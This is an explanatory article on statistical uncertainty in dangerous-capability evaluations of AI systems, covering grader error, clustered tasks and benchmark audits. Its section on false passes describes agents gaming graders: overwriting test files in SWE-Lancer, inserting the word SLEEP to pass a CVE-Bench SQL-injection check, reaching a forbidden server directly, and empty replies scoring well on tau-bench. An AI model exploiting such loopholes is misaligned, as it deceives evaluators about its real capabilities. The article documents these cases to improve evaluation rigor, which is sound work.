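# Confidence intervals for dangerous-capability estimates when the scoring model is wrong

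## What a confidence interval on a capability score covers and what it leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping someone make a weapon or automating the research that leads to stronger AI. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and government institutes and outside testers also run them. The result is usually one number, such as the share of tasks the system completed. Careful evaluators also report a range, most often a 95% confidence interval.

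The usual confidence interval covers only sampling error, which arises because a different set of tasks and attempts would have given a somewhat different score. This error shrinks as the evaluators add tasks. The interval leaves out structural errors, which can occur when the grading software misjudges runs, people disagree about what should count as a success, the formula behind the score has the wrong form, or the test fails to draw out everything the system can do. Adding runs doesn't reduce these errors, so a large evaluation can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

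### From task to threshold

An evaluation starts from a risk model, which describes the steps that could lead to harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a format for arguing that an AI model's cyber abilities pose no unacceptable risk. Developers first use the risk models to derive proxy tasks, which are small exercises that each stand in for part of a real attack. They then define the settings in which the AI model attempts these tasks and connect the results to the claim about risk.

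In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on 200 cyber tasks, in each of which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools such as a command line and runs it step by step. It has a set prompt and a limit on tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). The scaffold, prompt, token limit and any special training for the test make up the elicitation, which is how the developer tries to draw out the model's full ability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, treat such settings as part of what is being evaluated, alongside the model's name and version. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and the same model may well score differently in a better scaffold.

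The model attempts each task once, and a grader marks each run as pass or fail. Graders can be test code, language models or people. Here the grader is test code that checks for the right output. The recorded results are 60 passes and 140 failures. The failures include 20 runs that a reviewer flagged as cheating because the model reached the right output by a route the task's designers had not meant to leave open. Under the developer's rule, such runs count as failures.

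The capability estimate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The scoring model is everything used to turn the recorded runs into that estimate: the grader, the rule for disputed runs and the statistical model, here a plain average. The capability threshold, the level at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, is 40% in this case.

Whether 30% is safely below 40% depends on the quantity the developer wants to estimate, called the estimand. A natural estimand is the average of pᵢ over all the cyber tasks of this type that the developer might have used, where pᵢ is the probability that the model, with this scaffold and budget, truly completes task i in one attempt. The developer has only the grader's marks, which may not match true completion. The estimand is also limited to tasks of this type. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own narrow cyber suite, with tasks in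 areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, as covering only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. Relating a score on such a suite to real attacks requires a risk model, because no confidence interval on the score accounts for the capabilities the suite leaves out.

### What the 95% refers to

A single 95% confidence interval either contains the estimand or does not, so the 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. Suppose the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times, drawing new tasks and computing a new interval each time. The procedure has 95% coverage if 95% of those intervals contain the estimand.

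The simplest procedure for a pass rate treats each task as an independent toss of the same weighted coin. With p̂ for the recorded pass rate and n for the number of tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the recorded rate and its long-run average) and the interval are

SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ),  interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × SE.

For 60 passes in 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.0324, or 3.2 percentage points. The interval runs from about 24% to 36%, with its upper end below the threshold.

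The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows this curve, but with few tasks the approximation can be poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks. Dangerous-capability suites are often small and specialised. If a model passes none of 50 tasks, for example, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model is incapable. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, gives 0% to about 7% for the same data. In the running example, with 60 passes out of 200, the two methods nearly agree (Wilson gives 24% to 37%), so this problem does little harm.

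### When tasks resemble each other

The coin-toss formula also needs the tasks to be independent, and they often aren't. A cyber suite may contain ten variants of one web exploit. A model that can do one can probably do most of the others, so the ten tasks carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If tasks come in families of m and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the standard error grows by a factor of

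√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems for one small mathematics model and varied only how many templates they came from. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.65 points with 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The width of the ordinary interval hardly changed, so its coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.51.

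How much the interval widens depends on the kind of task. Within GSM-Symbolic templates, ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu put the correlation between tasks from one repository at about 0.04. If the 200 tasks in the invented evaluation form 20 families of ten, the repository figure widens the interval slightly, to between 23% and 37%. The template figure widens it to about 12% to 48%, and the developer can no longer rule out that the model is over the threshold. A cyber suite with many near-copies of the same tasks can therefore look far more precise than it is.

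Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, which account for families of related questions. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, which summarizes the paper, reports that on popular evaluations these can be more than three times as large as naive standard errors.

The bootstrap is another way to compute an interval, using simulation instead of a formula. A computer draws 200 results at random with replacement from the 200 recorded, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the pass rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the simulated pass rates is the interval. For the running example, this would again be about 24% to 36%. When tasks come in families, the computer draws whole families instead of single tasks, so that the interval reflects the variation between families.

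The family-level bootstrap captures variation between families only if there are enough families to draw from. In Qiu's test with ten templates, it reached a coverage of 0.85. On SWE-bench, coverage was 0.53 with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with all 40 from one, because a single source contains no information about how sources differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions or other systems and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to between 0.93 and 0.98 for the chance of success in one attempt. It did not restore coverage for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which matters when an attacker can try again. There, coverage stayed at 0.76 to 0.85 on the most concentrated sets.

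### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Two developers can run the same test, get the same score and correctly report intervals of different widths because they are estimating different quantities. The current names for these quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions that resemble them.

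In the notation above, benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the 200 tasks in hand. The tasks are given, and the only luck is in the attempts: on a repeat the model might solve a task it had failed. Generalized accuracy is the average over the wider population, and the luck of which tasks made it into the suite comes on top. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score over N tasks, with R attempts at each, as

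Var = ( σ_b² + μ_w / R ) / N,

where σ_b² is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and μ_w is the average variance between attempts at the same task. That is the variance for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy σ_b² drops out and μ_w/(NR) remains.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and calculated the interval an evaluator would get by pooling all 495 runs of a model as if they were independent. For generalized accuracy, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been, because repeated runs on the same problem are far from independent. For benchmark accuracy, it was about twice as wide as it should have been. With corrected intervals for performance on new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Unlimited runs on each problem would have narrowed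 the median model's interval by only 14%. These figures come from one benchmark, with the randomness of the models' output set fairly low, and extra runs would narrow the interval more at a higher setting.

The running example has one attempt per task, so the simple interval of 24% to 36% is reasonable for generalized accuracy if the tasks are independent. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, but we can't tell by how much from one attempt per task. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.74, the median in Zhou and colleagues, the interval for benchmark accuracy would be about 27% to 33%. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, also shows that the simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

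Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, regards the fixed set as the right target for comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population as the right target when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. A safety decision based on cyber tasks that stand in for attacks therefore needs the interval for the wider population. A developer who compares the narrow interval of 27% to 33% with a threshold about real-world ability is using an estimate that covers only the fixed set.

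Even the wider interval assumes that evaluators draw tasks at random from a defined population, which they hardly ever do. Zhou and colleagues chose their problems by recency and acknowledge that treating them as a sample from a population is an idealisation. The assumption is probably even less realistic for a cyber suite written by a handful of specialists.

Published error bars often leave the choice between the two targets unstated. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites results that Anthropic labelled as bootstrapped "within problems" without saying whether the bar is a standard error or an interval. Resampling within problems holds the problem set fixed, so such a bar seems to apply only to benchmark accuracy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in 2026, described consistent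 practice in this field as only beginning to emerge.

Keller and colleagues also offer the generalized linear mixed model as a way to narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. This regression gives every question its own difficulty and every AI system its own ability, and estimates them all together. On data from 22 language models, the NIST approach gave scores close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. The gain depends on further assumptions about how difficulties vary, and NIST claims it for statistical models that are "well specified". AISI has built a related Bayesian method, HiBayES, for results nested in domains and subdomains.

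### A wrong model and its narrow interval

A model is misspecified when it cannot match the process that produced the data, whatever values its parameters take. The econometrician Halbert White worked out in 1982 what an estimate does in that case. Suppose an analyst fits a wrong model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. As data accumulate, the estimate settles down just as it would for a right model. It settles on the value θ* that minimises

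E[ log g(Y) − log f(Y; θ) ],

where g is the real distribution of the data Y and f is the model's. The expression, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from reality, and θ* is the closest the model can get. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true value. It may or may not be the quantity that the analyst set out to measure.

The robust or "sandwich" standard error, the square root of A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, gives the correct spread of the estimate around θ* even when the model is wrong. Here A is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ* and B is the variance of its slope. When the model is right, A and B are equal and the formula reduces to the textbook one.

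A misspecified model can still estimate the quantity an evaluator wants. The pooled analysis that Zhou and colleagues criticised wrongly assumes that every problem has the same success rate. In their data, 79.7% of problems had either five passes or five failures in five runs; if every problem had a 70% success rate, the figure would be about 17%. But the model's pseudo-true value is still the average success rate, which is what the evaluator wants. Only the standard error is wrong, and a robust standard error that groups runs by problem corrects it.

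A robust standard error does not correct for a faulty grader. The scoring model in the running example equates a recorded pass with a true success, but the grader makes mistakes, so the estimate converges on the recorded pass rate rather than the true success rate. For a single pass rate, the sandwich formula gives the same variance as before, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, so the interval is still 24% to 36%. A test of fit would not detect the problem either, because a 30% chance of passing fits 60 passes out of 200 perfectly. The statistician David Freedman argued more generally in 2006 that the robust correction makes little difference if the model is nearly right, and that if the model is badly wrong, the analyst gets a sound standard error for a parameter of doubtful meaning.

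The damage to coverage is simple to compute. Let q be the rate on which the recorded score settles and θ the true rate, so that the bias is b = q − θ. The interval contains θ only when p̂ lands within 1.96 standard errors of it, while p̂ itself scatters around q. Hence

coverage ≈ Φ( 1.96 − |b|/SE ) − Φ( −1.96 − |b|/SE ),  with SE = √( q(1 − q)/n ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. With no bias this comes to 95%. Now suppose that the grader fails enough successful runs for a true rate of 38.4% (38.36% before rounding) to show up as a recorded rate of 30%.

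| Tasks | Typical 95% interval | Bias in standard errors | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% to 43% | 1.3 | about 75% |
| 200 | 24% to 36% | 2.6 | about 27% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 5.8 | under 0.1% |

The bias is 8.4 points in every row, but the standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks. At about 115 tasks, the interval is already as likely to miss the true rate as to contain it. The smallest evaluation is in one respect the safest of the three, because its interval extends past the 40% threshold and leaves open whether the model has reached it. The evaluator with 1,000 tasks would report with great confidence that the model is at least seven points below the threshold, when it is less than two points away.

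In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew, while intervals that accounted for the choice of grader and prompt kept 95% coverage.

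### Which errors average out

How common are errors of this stubborn sort? Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that with AI systems they are the normal case. Testing theory for humans starts from φ = θ + ε: a score φ is the true ability θ plus an error ε that averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. A tired pupil slips on one question and guesses right on another, and over a long test it evens out. Jo and Wilson hold that AI systems violate this assumption systematically. Their results shift with the wording of the question, with settings such as the sampling temperature, and with whatever else is in the prompt. For a question i the two authors write

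φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ,

with s for the effect of the wording xᵢ, r for that of the settings h and g for that of the context c. If an evaluator tries many wordings of question i, the average converges to θᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the average shift of the wordings tried. The noise ε disappears and δᵢ stays, unless the wordings are a fair sample of those that the question could naturally have.

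Jo and Wilson compared scores on original questions with average scores over 20 rewordings, for seven small open models and eight types of task. The gaps reached 15 percentage points in either direction. In what they call initial probes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, larger models from 2025, they found gaps of up to about 8 points on one task type and somewhat larger ones on GPQA. Messing found a smaller effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The size of the wording effect is therefore unsettled, and neither paper measured it on long cyber tasks with tools, where a model can recover from an awkward instruction or go wrong in many more places.

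Whether an error is systematic depends on what the evaluator resamples. In Jo and Wilson's results, the direction of the shift differed between models and between task types, so averaging over many types would cancel some of it. It did not cancel within a type, even though each figure was an average over 146 to 500 questions, presumably because questions of one type share a format. Suppose wording shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the shifts are independent across all 200 cyber tasks, they add 0.7 points of error to the final score. If the tasks in each of 20 families share a wording, the shifts add 2.2 points. If all 200 tasks begin with the same instruction, the full 10 points remain.

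Messing's variance formula makes this precise. Leaving out some of the interaction terms, it is

Var ≈ σ²_task/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_grader/M + σ²_task×grader/(N·M) + … + σ²_run/(N·V·M·R),

for N tasks, V prompts, M graders and R repeat runs. Every source of error is divided by the number of its own kind. An evaluation with one prompt and one grader has V = M = 1, and those two terms keep their full size when N goes from 200 to 1,000. In a safety benchmark with three language models as graders, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score to the graders and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt, so more tasks would have been a poor use of the budget.

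Messing acknowledges that averaging over more graders only brings the score closer to the average verdict of similar graders. If all of them overlook the same kind of success, averaging does not correct the error. Checking whether the verdicts are correct requires runs with independently known answers.

In the invented evaluation, a larger suite would reduce the error from the luck of single attempts, the particular mix of tasks and a bug in one task's test code. It would not reduce the error from a fault in the test code that all tasks share, from counting the 20 flagged runs as failures, or from the token limit, which pushes every run in the same direction. AISI's cyber tests cap each task at 2.5 million tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's researchers say that removing the cap would raise success rates so much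 that they could no longer reliably estimate how long a task the newest models can handle.

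## How graders misjudge runs, and what that does to the score

In the invented evaluation, the grader's errors lowered the success rate from a true 38.4% to a recorded 30%. Two numbers describe how reliable a grader is. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. This grader has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98, so it fails a quarter of the runs in which the model completed the task and passes one in fifty of the runs in which the model did not.

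### How the true rate becomes the recorded rate

A run can earn a pass in two ways. Either the model succeeds, with probability θ, and the grader passes the success, or the model fails, with probability 1 − θ, and the grader passes the failure. The recorded pass rate p is the sum

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp),

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Of the 200 runs in the example, about 77 are true successes, and the grader passes 57.5 of them on average. It also passes 2.5 of the other 123, which brings the total to the recorded 60.

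Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se).

False passes raise the score and false failures lower it. They cancel when the true rate equals (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)], which is 7.4% for this grader. The recorded rate is too high for systems whose true rate is below 7.4% and too low for systems above it.

| True success rate | Recorded pass rate | Share of recorded passes that are false |
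|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 7.4% | 7.4% | 25% |
| 38.4% | 30.0% | 4% |
| 80% | 60.4% | 0.7% |

Success is often rare on the hardest dangerous-capability tasks. At a true success rate of 1%, there are 99 failures for every success, so even a small error rate on failures can produce more false passes than real ones. Nearly three quarters of the recorded passes are then false. The problem is worse if the developer only wants to know whether the model can ever complete such a task, because a model that cannot do any of the 200 tasks would still have a 98% chance of at least one recorded pass.

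Better graders help, but when the true rate is 1%, a grader would need a specificity of about 99.9% to keep false passes to a tenth of all passes. Demonstrating that specificity would take roughly 3,600 known failures graded without a false pass.

Grading errors also make progress look smaller than it is. When the true rate rises by 10 points, the recorded rate rises by only 7.3 points, because the slope of the formula is Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J). If a model's true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the recorded rate rises only from 2.7% to 3.5%.

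### Successes that graders fail

Much of the evidence on false failures comes from software engineering. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, a model must change a program so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Some tests check the repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to remove tests that reject correct repairs.

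That review missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or problem description for 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required one particular implementation and would fail an equally good fix.

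The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and this selection overrepresents faulty problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share would be 16.4%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", and the two findings may not conflict. A modest share of faulty problems matters little while models fail mostly for lack of skill. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up more of the remaining failures. If every correct repair were rejected on all 82 faulty problems, a perfect system could score at most 83.6%.

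OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a pipeline that searches model attempts, task data and traces of failed runs for likely faults.

A single fault in the grading code can also change a model's overall score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected several cases in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks that includes cybersecurity and AI research, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. CORE-Bench asks agents (AI systems that act step by step with tools) to reproduce results from scientific papers. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

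Kirgis and colleagues also re-examined the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight the database or grading was wrong. When they dropped these tasks, the average pass^5 score of 13 models (the chance that a model succeeds in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

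The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the 25 dropped tasks, so removing that half of the test roughly doubled the average. The new average is a fair estimate for the full test only if the models would have done as well on repaired versions of the dropped tasks as on the sound ones. They might not have, because some of the dropped tasks may have been hard as well as broken.

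Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models judged every run from its full record, including screenshots, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them. In 16 of the 150 runs, or 10.7% (95% interval 6.7% to 16.6%), the agent had succeeded but the grader had rejected the result. Another seven runs failed because the task was broken. In one, the agent had to read the battery level on a machine that reported no battery.

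Error rates depended heavily on the type of check. On WebArena, where graders partly match text answers, five of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. On WorkArena, where graders check records in a business database, the reviewers found no errors in 24 verdicts. These rates are rough because each benchmark had so few runs. The reviewers also disagreed, and their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts on the same 104 runs, broken tasks included, ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

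The error rate among recorded failures also differs from the share of successes that a grader misses. In the running example, about 19 of the 140 recorded failures (14%) are really successes, while the grader misses 25% of all successes. Converting one figure to the other requires the pass rate and an audit of passes as well as failures, but Dong and colleagues audited only failures.

The case closest to a safety decision comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's staff read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some failures looked spurious because the task was ambiguous or relied on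 tools the agent lacked. Excluding seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The corrected estimate was well inside the 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and it did not change METR's judgement that the risk was low. METR still called the procedure "highly biased" because its staff had read only failures. Correcting false failures while leaving false passes alone can only raise the estimate.

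METR later revised its whole test suite. It removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. The estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also added 73 tasks, which probably changed the mix of difficulty, so scoring errors account for an unknown part of these shifts.

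### Failures that graders pass

False passes are harder to notice, because evaluators have less reason to look into a run that seems to have worked. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate two requirements for a benchmark. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates a completed task, so a weak test that accepts a wrong repair violates it. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question, so a task with a shortcut violates it.

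Zhu and colleagues turned these requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items for benchmark developers include isolating the agent from the correct answers, showing with an automatic solver that each task is solvable, and investigating surprising patterns, such as agents that pass only the hard tasks. Where the grader checks the final state of a computer system, another item is whether it recognises every state a successful agent could reach. The checklist also covers reporting, including statistical significance and the results of simple baseline agents.

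The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten in reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effects of these faults, since a checklist can only identify them.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the customer asks for something impossible | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
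| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Score about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | Checks accept irrelevant extra text and, on some tasks, empty replies | Score 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the release and no longer match the checks | Score 28 points too low for one agent |

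The empty-reply agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. τ-bench therefore had large errors in both directions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for runs wrongly marked as failures and found that the scores were too low, while Zhu and colleagues looked for undeserved passes and found that the scores could be too high. An evaluator who looks for and corrects only one kind of error may make a score less accurate.

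The most relevant case for dangerous capabilities is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. One of its attacks is time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker sends the database a question with an instruction to pause if the answer is yes, and reads the answer from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log. But the command could appear in the log without the database executing it, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

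The researchers discovered another fault after noticing that agents kept passing the test for one attack in trial runs. The attack required tricking the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server directly over the network they shared with it. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed that route.

Under the bias formula, false passes can add at most 1 − Sp to the score, so the SLEEP check's excess of 32.5 points means its specificity was 0.675 or lower. A grader with a specificity of 0.675 and the running example's sensitivity of 0.75 would record about 33% for a model with a true rate of 1%, so a nearly harmless model would appear close to the developer's 40% threshold.

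There is still little evidence about cyber graders. Zhu and colleagues also applied their checklist to Cybench, but CVE-Bench is the only cyber test for which they report a measured grading error. In Cybench, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a hidden string. Exact strings are much easier to check than the traces of an attack, so the CVE-Bench figures probably don't carry over to tests like Cybench. The audits by OpenAI, METR, Kirgis and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues mostly concern programming, customer service and office software, and none of them measured the error rate of a biology grader. When a biology evaluation asks for a written laboratory plan, the grader has to judge whether the plan would work, and error rates for test code are a poor guide to how often that judgment is wrong.

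### Whether passing code is good enough

Some apparent false passes arise because evaluators disagree about what quantity they are estimating. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared two ways of grading the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes.

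Comparing 38% with zero makes the tests look worse than they were. Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, and only one of those lacked the core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission fit to merge, compared with 1.3 hours to complete an average task from scratch.

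A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, covering 95 problems, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

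The 68% shows that people are imperfect graders too. Some of the rejected human patches may have failed to meet newer standards, and some reviewers may be stricter than others. METR's adjustment assumes reviewers are as harsh on good AI patches as on good human ones, but nobody has checked this.

How well fitness to merge measures success depends on the capability being evaluated. The maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. These are false passes on any reasonable definition. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A cyber evaluator should not count bad style as failure, because a clumsy exploit that works is a success for an attacker. When the capability is automating AI research, later work builds on the code and poor quality slows it down, so the lower figure, based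 on fitness to merge, may be closer to what the evaluator wants to know.

Even then, it would not be a limit on the models' ability. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. It adds that better prompting might fix many of the faults.

The choice of estimand also helps explain an apparent conflict between METR's and OpenAI's findings. OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that could reject correct repairs. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would accept. That sample is small (a Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 18%), and OpenAI chose its problems for their difficulty. But the maintainers also applied a stricter standard. Rejecting a repair that works but is badly written is a mistake if the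 estimand is working code, but correct if it is code fit to merge.

### Why more tasks don't help

Grading mistakes usually bias a pass-or-fail score, even when they are completely random and the test is long. Suppose a grader reverses 5% of its verdicts by chance, whether they are passes or failures. If the true success rate is 50%, the errors cancel on average. If the true rate is 1%, the expected recorded rate is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%, because there are far more failures than successes for the grader to get wrong. Adding tasks reduces random variation, but it brings the score closer to 5.9% rather than to the true 1%.

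If 60 cyber tasks use the same check for a pause command, a mistake in that check is one error that affects 60 results. Adding 60 more tasks with the same check gives no new information about that mistake. Faults in separate tasks are more likely to be mixed, with some raising the score and others lowering it, but they often follow a pattern too. Difficult tasks tend to have more possible solutions, and a test written around one solution may reject the rest. Sensitivity would then be lowest on the tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

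Some of these errors have little effect on comparisons between models. When METR dropped the seven suspect tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them barely changed. The absolute time horizons, which matter for a capability threshold, were still uncertain.

Other errors depend on the system under test, so they also distort comparisons. The faulty τ-bench tasks reward passive agents. A test that accepts only one particular implementation favours a model that saw the original repair in training over an equally skilled model that did not. In METR's maintainer study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality, so an evaluator interested in mergeable code would not treat the two as nearly tied.

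Stronger models may also be harder to grade. They can find valid solutions that the test's author did not foresee, which lowers sensitivity, and they can find more loopholes, which lowers specificity. (Whether deliberately using a loophole should ever count as success is a separate dispute.) Suppose the developer in the running example tests a successor whose true rate is 10 points higher, at 48.4%. With the same grader error rates, the recorded score rises from 30% to 37.3%. If the successor's unusual solutions reduce sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.65, the score rises by only 2.5 points, to 32.5%, which is a quarter of the true improvement.

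### Finding errors in the logs

A pass or fail mark doesn't show how the grader reached it, so evaluators have to check the record of the run. Kirgis and colleagues call this log analysis and define it as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. They advise evaluators to first decide which error to look for and check that the logs are complete. The next steps are to write a precise rule for labelling runs, compare the labels with human judgements on fresh examples, and see how the labels relate to passes and failures.

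On τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks where the agents' combined success rate was below 5%, and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse. These patterns suggest a faulty task, since greater skill should not normally hurt. They then gave language models the instructions, the log and the expected answer, but not the recorded result, and asked whether the run deserved a pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

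Language models were useful for a first search but flagged too many sound tasks to be relied on alone. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The human verdicts are also uncertain, since a team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and the two teams agreed on 41.

A language model that reads logs is also a grader with its own errors, and it is expensive to use when logs run to a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing more runs. Their results support this for finding faulty tasks, but don't justify replacing one automatic verdict with another unless the evaluator knows the new error rates and corrects for them.

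Incomplete logs weaken the method further. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one of their two language models detected 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

When passes are rare, a developer can read all of them. At a true rate of 1%, the grader in the running example would pass five or six of the 200 runs, and a careful reviewer could throw out the false ones in a few days at most. The remaining grading errors could only make the score too low. That is the dangerous direction, and reading failures at random is a poor way to catch such errors. On average, the some 194 recorded failures would include only half a missed success, so a reviewer who read 50 of them would find nothing about 88% of the time.

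## Correcting a score for a grader with known error rates

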